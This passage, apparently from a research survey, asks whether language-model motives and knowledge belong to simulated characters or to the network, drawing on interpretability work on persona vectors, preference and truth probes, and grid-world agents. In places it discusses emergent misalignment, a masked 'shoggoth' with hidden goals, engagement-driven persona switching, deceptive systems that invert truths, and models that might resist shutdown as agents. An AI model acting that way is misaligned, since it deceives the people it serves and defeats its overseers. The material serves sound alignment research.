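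The definition leaves open what has these states. Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that one reason for this view is that a model behaves too differently from one conversation to the next for a single set of beliefs and desires to fit it. They take seriously the possibility that minds should be divided by persona rather than by conversation, so that a conversation that drifts from one character to another involves two minds in succession.

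They consider the objection that the second character still has access to what the network stored earlier in the conversation. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, likewise kept his memories, and most people think of him as the same man before and after. Whether or not the two characters are the same individual, much of the information in such a conversation seems to persist while the apparent values change.

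*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further than Chalmers and argues that characters plausibly have real mental states. It relies on Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it allows more efficient and reliable predictions than a lower-level description would. If Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, the queen's desire for order at court helps predict what the queen will do next. But Roberta's ideas about the queen and her wish to keep the game going predict it equally well, and they also explain what happens when Roberta breaks character, so there is no need to credit the queen with a mind of her own.

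They argue that nobody occupies Roberta's position in a conversation with a language model. Successive replies may come from different copies of a model, or even from different models, and the network shows no unified psychology outside conversations. The character is also more than the user's invention, unlike the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can both guess whether an assistant will refuse a request and then find out, whereas two castaways would have no reason to agree about the ball's opinions.

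Keeling and Street's conclusion depends on Dennett's view, which they don't try to prove, and on the network having no mind of its own. If the network had stable goals that explained the Assistant's conduct, the network would be like Roberta and the Assistant like the queen. The philosophical case for attributing motives to the character therefore can't show that the network lacks them.

### Characters in the network's activity

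Research on the internal activity of networks has found some of the structure that the theory would lead one to expect. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in that activity corresponding to character traits. They prompted a model to display a trait, prompted it to suppress the trait, and compared its average activations $\bar{h}$ in the two conditions:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{display}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppress}}$$

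Steering with the vector means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations, which strengthens the trait. Subtracting it weakens the trait. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues found seven vectors in two small models, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The vectors also predicted how further training would change a model's personality, although several tended to shift together. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, is less clearly a character trait than the others. A model may invent an answer because it lacks the right one, because its character would rather answer than admit ignorance, or for both reasons.

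Wang and colleagues found a related feature in GPT-4o by comparing the model with versions that had begun to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They named it the "toxic persona" feature, and it influenced this change more than any other feature. Increasing its activity produced misaligned answers, and reducing its activity suppressed them. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, which suggests that the narrow training drew on an existing representation of a type of person.

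To map characters more generally, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their average activity in each. It took four dimensions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the most important dimension, which the researchers named the Assistant Axis, ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. Steering base models along this axis brought out helpful human characters, so some of this structure must have existed before post-training.

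*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models drifting away from the Assistant's usual position, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. When the researchers kept the models' internal activity within its normal range, the models behaved more stably. They conclude that post-training ties models "only loosely" to the Assistant's region. These findings fit a distribution over characters better than a single character fixed by training.

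Beckmann and Butlin tried a more selective intervention on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that it uses when writing later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these results towards the Assistant, but only for the model's own earlier turns, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a language model every time with the shifted ones. The experiment was small, and a model's description of itself could express a belief as much as a trait. Still, the result shows that character can depend on internal states that the transcript doesn't determine.

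Comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-trained models inherit most of the relevant concepts. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of the features they examined were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work equally well on base models and their post-trained counterparts. These findings support the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from concepts already in the base model. Post-training may still add something important, since some of the few new features relate to refusal. Researchers may also find inherited features easier to recognise, and so underestimate how many are new.

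#### A shared scale of preferences

If each character has its own motives, the network might represent them separately or use one mechanism with different settings. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated this by repeatedly offering models a choice between two tasks. They used the choices to score how much a model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activity. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions on tasks it hadn't seen correlated at 0.87 with the actual scores. Steering along the probe's direction could change the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%.

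They then prompted the model to play an evil character. Its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only tracked the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, even though it was trained only on the Assistant. In a separate test, the probe scored harmful responses lower than harmless ones for the Assistant but higher for the evil character. The direction apparently represents, at least in part, the current character's preferences.

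These results fit the view that motives belong to characters, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of further preferences shared by all the characters. However, the probe did not transfer between the Assistant and a version of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned as a sadist, and steering Qwen along the probe's direction had no comparable effect. The shared scale may be limited to smaller models or to characters created by prompts.

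The same probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma. This may be because the Assistant prefers saying true things, which is a simpler explanation than the network representing truth and preference in the same way. If so, a probe for the Assistant's preferences should react to truth even if the network also represents truth elsewhere.

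### From operating system to masked shoggoth

Anthropic's researchers describe a range of opinions about how much of a language model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. The network has no goals of its own, and any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. The creature has goals that may be quite unlike a person's, and it could use the Assistant to further them or drop the mask.

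An intermediate view is that a router, a fairly simple mechanism, chooses which character to simulate. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different personality. Each personality might sincerely want to be helpful, while the system as a whole behaves as though it wanted to hold the user's attention. The switch from Alice to Bob is another example. Understanding every character in such a system would not be enough to predict its behavior, because the choice of character serves an aim that none of them has.

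Alternatively, a different human-like character might be playing the Assistant for its own reasons, or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without intending to. In both cases, the people and plots in the training text still explain the behavior, but the Assistant's motives do not.

One argument for the operating-system end of the range is that a network already able to simulate people pursuing goals doesn't need to develop separate goals. It can produce the behaviour that developers reward by adapting one of those simulated people. However, networks trained by reward alone, starting from random parameters and without human games, have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Their pursuit of victory can't come from a simulated person, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without one.

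Text that models write outside the dialogue format gives mixed evidence for this view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A model with its own goals would presumably not pursue them that way. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a dialogue, it changed the subject every time. Something like the Assistant's reluctance was present even though the prompt wasn't addressed to the Assistant.

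Anthropic is confident that personas are important to explaining how assistants behave, but less sure that they explain it completely or will remain a good explanation as post-training grows. Its researchers' impression was that the large increase in post-training during 2025 had not made the persona theory less useful. Post-training has grown further since then, and their results are mostly from earlier models.

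### Preference and the toss of a coin

A coin-flip experiment raises the possibility that the Assistant's motives affect predictions that ought to have nothing to do with them. Anthropic's researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on the toss of a coin. In one version, heads meant working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Counting only these two answers, it gave heads a probability of

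$$\frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.01} \approx 0.99$$

The full experiment had 50 prompts, which paired each of five tasks that the model liked with each of five that it disliked. Each pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped, which ruled out a habit of writing "heads" as the explanation. The post-trained model consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, whereas its base model typically stayed near 50%.

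The model was writing the user's words, so the result is hard to explain as a choice the Assistant made in its own turn. If the network itself has acquired preferences similar to the Assistant's, they could influence everything it writes, as the shoggoth view suggests. Or the network may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters, so the simulated user also prefers the harmless task.

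Post-training may also simply have made text that leads towards harmful content less likely, and writing "tails" makes a request for a poisoning program the natural next topic. An experiment using only harmless tasks, some of which the model prefers to others, would help to distinguish this from a general effect of preference. If the effect disappeared, avoidance of harmful text would be the better explanation.

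It is also unclear whether the model's belief about the coin has changed. A user who reports a coin toss may be lying or choosing the task they wanted all along, so the probability that the next word is "heads" isn't quite the probability that the coin landed heads. One could ask the Assistant directly, in the same situation, for the chance that a fair coin lands heads. If it answered 50% while the model still wrote "heads" in the user's message, its stated knowledge would be intact and the preference would be affecting only the model's continuation of the text. If it gave a higher figure, the preference would be affecting its stated beliefs too.

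### Characters who know different things

The division between a knowledgeable network and a motivated character works best when every character has the same information. It is harder to apply when changing the character also changes what the model appears to know. When Balog and Bakken told models to act like a Norwegian fifth-grader, the models' accuracy barely fell, so naming an ignorant character in a prompt may not be enough to make a model act ignorant. Training can have a larger effect. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

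The network had learned to simulate someone for whom 38 was the right number of states, though it probably still had the information that there are now 50. A single change to its training examples altered its style, its apparent place in history and the facts it stated, because all three belong to the same kind of person. An account in which the character has only motives would not predict the change in the number of states the network gave.

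Probes can help show how deep such a change goes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models playing 15 historical figures. All 15 more readily defended claims that people of their time believed than matched claims that those people would have considered false. But role-play changed the network's internal representation of truth much less than emergent misalignment did. In misaligned models, harmful falsehoods moved towards the region that the probe associated with truth, and the effect was strongest for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

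Beckmann and Butlin use findings like these to distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. They also describe work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true claims from false ones changed with the role a model was playing. If this holds generally, a probe can't be assumed to measure what the network knows independently of its character. It may measure what the current character accepts, as with the probe for preferences.

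Knowledge can also influence behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without giving it any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. This counts against Broersen's claim that chatbots never base their behaviour on the knowledge they state. It also shows why it can be difficult to change a model's knowledge without changing its propensities, since a fact about a character can be an instruction for simulating it.

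*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a training method that tries to keep motive and knowledge separate from the start. Another model, guided by a written set of values, writes short first-person reflections on ordinary pre-training documents. Developers insert these into the documents, each after a marker that signals a change of speaker, and train the network to predict both. The network is supposed to learn about the world from the documents and about the Assistant's values from the reflections. Post-training then attaches the Assistant to the character the network has already learned. The separation is still incomplete, because each reflection has to draw on the facts in its document.

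## The view that the network itself holds beliefs and goals

On the third view, beliefs and goals belong to the network itself, whichever character it is writing. Some of its internal states keep track of how the world is, others favour some outcomes over others, and the two together produce what it does. In the simplest version, the network gives each possible state of the world $s$ a probability $b(s)$. It also gives a value $V(s, a)$ to the result of taking action $a$ in that state, and it takes the action with the highest expected value:

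$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,V(s, a)$$

Suppose an agent has to cross a river and thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is open. Going to the bridge is worth 10 to the agent if the bridge is open and −5 if it is closed, while a long detour is worth 4 either way. The agent heads for the bridge because going there has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which is more than 4. It would take the detour if it came to think the bridge was only 50% likely to be open, or if an open bridge became worth only 7 to it. The detour would be the same in both cases, but on this view, if the agent is a network, its internals determine whether its belief or its goal changed.

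A network would fit this view even if it wanted only to finish its current task and had none of the masked shoggoth's sinister goals.

### Knowing what people value without caring

The idea is older than language models. Some writers on AI safety argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand very well what people meant, and that the danger was that it would have no reason to act on this understanding. They were answering an earlier worry that a powerful machine would misunderstand its instructions, as genies do in stories.

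Language models can explain human values fluently, and will often agree in conversation to let someone shut them down. Pessimists find this unimpressive, because the same model will write as a cat or a rock if the system prompt tells it to. They compare the model to an alien actress whose captors force her to perform in a play. Her character's obedience in the script doesn't show whether she will rebel after the show. Pessimists add that a selection process can produce something that doesn't pursue what it was selected for. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it gave people a taste for sugar and sex, and they went on to invent ice cream and condoms, which satisfy those tastes without serving reproduction.

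Optimists object that the actress had goals of her own before anyone trained her, whereas a network starts with random parameters. They also point to how networks generalise. A small network trained on 80% of the possible additions modulo 59, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, learned a method that also worked on the remaining 20%, although countless other rules would have fitted the training examples equally well. They add that a model that responds to "I spilled something" by fetching a sponge is useful even if it is only playing a role. When such models fail, they tend to fail incompetently, for example by repeating themselves, rather than by skilfully pursuing a different goal.

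The pessimists' best reply is that predicting people is different from resembling them. For example, a text might give the output of a one-way code and then the message that produced it. The writer started with the message, but a perfect predictor would have to work it out from the output. A network that predicts people well may therefore work differently from them internally. A network agreeing in conversation to be shut down is also different from it allowing a shutdown when it is acting as an agent and notices somebody reaching for the switch.

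The argument shows that a system can know what people value without acting on it, but an encyclopedia also contains this knowledge and doesn't act on it. A system's indifference to human values is a reason for concern only if the system cares about something else. Finding out whether a network does requires some idea of what a belief or goal inside it would look like.

### Representations and dispositions to act

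The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They check models against five conditions from the philosophy of mind and find strong evidence that models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules.

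| Condition | What it requires | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes identified what was on each square of Othello-GPT's board with an error rate of 1.7% |
| Causal power | Those states affect what the system does | Editing the states changed the moves that Othello-GPT predicted |
| Reasoning | They combine much as ordinary reasoning would | Networks trained on the output of a hidden process came to represent how likely each hidden state was |
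| Structure | Relations between the states mirror relations between things | GPT-3, given examples of only some compass directions, could name the others |
| Selection | A selective process produced them | Training favours states that help with prediction |

Some of the conditions are harder to meet than others. A thermometer carries information about temperature, so carrying information would not by itself distinguish a network from a very simple device. Fewer systems meet the condition of causal power, and there is good evidence that Othello-GPT does.

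On many theories, a system cannot have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs, so representations alone are not enough for belief. Robert Stalnaker, for example, defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. By these definitions, a network with no goals would have no beliefs, however much information it contained. Beliefs and desires could still be separable by intervention, since new evidence can change a belief without changing a desire.

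Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on dispositions is suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents divide a large objective into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails, behavior that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. However, their objectives come from the user's prompt, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given them only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a request. The objection about prompts seems the weakest, because employees also get their tasks from someone else and are still trying to finish them.

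A more serious problem is that slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its actions as varied means to one end. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a different agent, much as Chalmers argues, in which case the goals belong to something more like a character than the network. The second is that a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs. The network could have that goal, but the proposal is hard to test because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please someone.

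### Conditions for a belief and for a goal

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four conditions that an internal state should at least roughly meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Accuracy alone is not enough, because true statements about settled questions also tend to be easy to check online and widely believed, and a probe might detect one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that separated true from false statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

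Coherence means that the state should respect logic and stay the same when a claim is reworded. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a model assigns to even and odd should add up to 1.

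Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job candidates. Research by Marks and Tegmark gives weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

Use means that the model should act on the state as one acts on a belief. If someone edits the state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

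The use condition is the hardest to check, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, knowing the truth helps an honest system to state it and a deceptive system to state the opposite.

| | Takes the statement to be true | Takes the statement to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to inform | "True" | "False" |
| Aims to mislead | "False" | "True" |

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions concern only beliefs, but they suggest similar ones for goals. A goal can't be true or false, so instead of accuracy, one could require that it predict the network's choices in situations other than those used to identify it. It should also stay the same when only the evidence changes, as Andreas's account of desire requires. Coherence would mean that a network that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C, whatever the wording of the options.

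Uniformity would mean that the same goal operates across tasks and, if the goal belongs to the network itself, across characters. The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma does poorly on this criterion, since it partly followed the preferences of an evil character when the model played one. Use would mean that strengthening the goal makes the network pursue it by whatever means it believes will work. For example, an agent with a stronger wish to enter a locked room should look harder for the key, but only if it thinks it needs the key.

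Testing whether a network uses a belief thus requires assumptions about its goals, and testing its goals requires assumptions about its beliefs. Researchers could address this by editing both. In the table, changing either the belief or the goal reverses the answer, and changing both restores it. To tell whether an edit changed a belief or a goal, researchers could check the network's answers on other subjects. An edit to one belief should change only the answers that depend on it, while an edit that makes an honest system deceptive should reverse its answers on every subject.

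### Why a successful probe is not enough

Most of this research begins with a probe, but a probe can succeed without finding a representation that the network uses. Suppose Othello-GPT stored only the list of moves so far. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from that list, even though the network had no representation of the board. Or the network might represent the board and use it, while the probe reads another trace of the same information that has no effect on the network's next move.

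Simple probes reduce the danger that the probe, rather than the network, works out the information, because they can't do much calculation of their own. Editing the activity that the probe reads tests whether the network uses that information. In Othello-GPT, such edits changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board.

Even then, it may be unclear whose belief the researchers have found. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied small parts of the network's activity from one example to another. One part held a colour, and copying it changed the answer to the copied colour about as strongly for questions about reality as for questions about Anna's belief. A different part, active where the question appeared, determined whether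 the model answered with Anna's belief or the real colour.

Finding "blue" with a probe in the part that holds the colour would not be enough to show whether the network believed the cup was blue or only believed that Anna thought so. Perhaps networks store the Assistant's beliefs in the same unlabelled way, though the experiment didn't test this. Steele and colleagues also caution that searching for edits that work can turn up a part of the activity that isn't the network's own mechanism. They therefore rely on the overall pattern of results, including the finding that a part identified using questions about belief also controls answers about reality.

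### Facts that a model encodes but almost never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what models contain with what they express. They counted a model as knowing an answer to the extent that it scores correct answers above incorrect ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

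If a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks five of them properly gives $K = 5/6$.

The researchers calculated $K$ from three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and one internal score. The external scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple probe of the model's activity, which they trained on about 2,000 other questions. They tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

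For all three models, the internal score showed more knowledge than any external score, by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of the questions, even though the model had never produced it.

The probe's advantage can't be fully explained by recognition being easier than recall, as it is when people recognise names they can't recall. The models also had a chance to recognise the answer when they judged whether it was true, and the probe still did better. A stronger objection is that the definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, and the study tried only three. Some other prompt might get the model to state the facts, in which case they would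 be in its conditional distribution after all.

If no prompt would elicit the information that a probe finds, two networks could have the same outputs but store different information. But the information might then be of little use to the network. The probe learned from labelled examples which patterns of activity go with correct answers, and the network may have no mechanism for recognizing those patterns. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the internal score does well on accuracy, but it remains unproven that the network uses it.

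Probably no motive keeps these facts out of the models' answers, since nothing suggests that a model prefers not to name a singer's record label. A network can contain a fact that almost never appears in its answers, even if it has no inclination to withhold that fact.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusals are a better place to look for something like an inclination. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the activity of three small chat models at the last token of a user's request and at the last token before the reply. The informative cases were those in which a model wrongly accepted a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one.

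At the end of the request, a model's internal activity grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model went on to refuse looked like other harmless requests. Just before the reply, activity grouped mainly by whether the model refused or accepted, and the refused harmless requests looked like refused harmful ones. In Llama 2, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the direction separating refusals from acceptances, where 1 would mean the directions were the same.

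To check whether the directions have different effects, the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added an instruction to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Steering along the harmfulness direction began to change the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If both directions represented a single tendency to find requests objectionable, steering along either one should have changed the answers in the same way.

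The refusal direction may partly encode a bias toward negative words, which would also favour "No". A refusal is also a response rather than a goal. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that a network's judgement about a request can conflict with its response, although the two usually agree. They did not look for whatever makes harm a reason to refuse, which is where a motive would be.

### Beliefs and choices in a grid world

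Two studies examine beliefs and goals together in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In both, the model moves around a small grid, where researchers can calculate the best move exactly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, showed a language model a whole grid as text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They trained a probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason, and used the probe to map what the model seemed to represent. The map was correct for roughly 70% of squares. It showed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but showed walls only vaguely.

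On average, 82.5% of the model's moves would have been optimal if this map had been accurate. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map. This suggests the model often pursued the right goal with a faulty picture of its surroundings.

However, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, so the map fitted its behaviour slightly worse than the grid itself did. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also means more moves can count as optimal. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would count as optimal by chance even on a wrong map.

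Other tests suggest that something besides reaching the goal influenced the model. When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It may have slightly preferred keys or mistakenly believed that it would need one, and its choices alone don't show which.

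Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activity. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They built decoders of different sizes to check whether the decoder was solving the maze by itself. If it were, the largest should have done best, but a medium-sized one did better overall.

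#### Splitting a bad move into two parts

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. The agent had to collect a key and unlock a door on the way to a goal in a nine-by-nine grid, and the researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They used probes to estimate the probability of each state the agent might be in, where a state comprised its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. To infer preferences, they assigned each state a value, $g$, and adjusted the values until moves towards higher-valued states matched the model's choices as closely as possible.

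They then calculated each move's regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best move in each possible state, averaged over the states the model might believe it is in. Writing $g(a)$ for the value of the state that move $a$ leads to, regret has two parts:

$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}[g(a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} g(a')] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(a')]}_{\text{value of perfect information}}$$

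In the paper's worked example, an agent that is unsure of its position moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Given its beliefs, moving up would have been best, at 3.95. If it could learn its position before choosing, it could expect 5.34. The belief–action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, the amount the agent loses by not acting on its own beliefs and preferences. It loses another 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39 by not knowing its position.

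The researchers compared moves that they forced the model to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by 43% while the decoded beliefs became less certain. The gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, in states that were not used to train the probes. If these measurements are sound, the model acted more consistently with what it represented, although it did not represent its surroundings more precisely.

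The model had no obvious reason to become less certain, since the whole grid remained in its context. Yet the probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. A likely explanation is that activity near the end of reasoning contains more about the next move and less about the map, as Arghal and colleagues also found. The rise in the value of information may then reflect what a probe can recover at that point rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

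The inferred preferences are a bigger weakness. On held-out states, these preferences predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among the four moves would get 25%. A poor estimate of what an agent wants will produce a gap even if the agent always acts on its wishes. The estimate was better after reasoning, which may explain some of the fall in the gap.

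When the researchers fitted the same kind of values to the best possible moves in another grid, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The network's activity evidently contained enough information to choose good moves, but that doesn't show the network used it.

Some evidence for a gap doesn't depend on the inferred preferences. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about it. They also questioned it about nearby walls, the key and the door at many points during its reasoning. The move it favoured changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were correct throughout. However, the questions required separate runs of the model and may have drawn out information that played no part in the original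 decision.

Adding these answers improved a forecast of when the model would soon abandon a best move. The forecast scored 0.273 when it used only the model's progress and its confidence in that move, and 0.334 when it also used the answers. Random ranking scores 0.066. Forecasts based on beliefs as well as current choices were therefore somewhat better than forecasts based on choices alone, but a currently favoured move is not the same as a goal.

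#### Changing the text and changing the activity

Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model by changing its written reasoning. When they combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched that reasoning a probability of at least 0.60, and the move it had originally made on that grid no more than 0.17. They also added a sentence declaring the model's second choice correct. The model always switched if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 when the sentence was added, and switched in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was 0.95 or more.

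Changing the network's activity had much less effect. A probe applied to the activity at the end of the reasoning so far could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But steering that activity towards a particular move produced the move only 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activity at the last 12 tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

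The researchers may have edited the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by editing all layers at once, either where it read the grid or immediately before it answered. Neither study found an edit that changed what the model believed about the grid without changing what it favoured, or the reverse. The most effective intervention, a sentence stating that the correct move is up, doesn't separate them either. It might change the model's belief about where the goal is, change its preference among the moves, or simply make "up" a more likely next word.

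## Whether behaviour alone can tell motive from knowledge

One action can fit very different pairs of beliefs and goals. This makes it hard to infer a language model's beliefs and goals from its behaviour, which is mostly how people infer each other's. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the last two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. Bob has nevertheless been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

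Perhaps Alice wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In the second case her goal and her belief are both reversed, so she acts the same way.

An animal's motive is usually easy to identify. A dog wants food, so its behaviour near an unattended plate shows what it believes about the plate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for language models both motive and belief are uncertain. It is also hard to check a chatbot's words against its actions, because in conversation it acts only by producing words.

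Watching Alice play more hands of poker would help an observer identify her motive. If Bob's cards lay face up and she could see that she was winning, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she was acting out of love. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns a harder problem that remains even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

### Three absurd splits of one policy

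A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann try to split it into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. The reward function corresponds to motive. The planner includes everything that turns motive into action, such as beliefs, reasoning and biases, so it corresponds to knowledge and skill in using it.

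Take an assistant that answers ordinary chemistry questions and refuses questions about making poisons. A sensible split would be that it knows chemistry and wants to avoid harm. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supplies three others:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for every action | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule: answer chemistry questions, refuse poison questions |
| 1 for whatever that rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
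| −1 for whatever that rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The first assistant wants nothing. The second wants only to do exactly what it does, and the third hates everything it does and always picks the option it considers worst. All three produce the same outputs as the sensible assistant, so no one could distinguish the four by reading their transcripts.

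Preferring the simplest split doesn't settle which split is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. In the simplest pair that fits the policy, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes little code, so for any split there is another, about equally simple, in which the agent wants the exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

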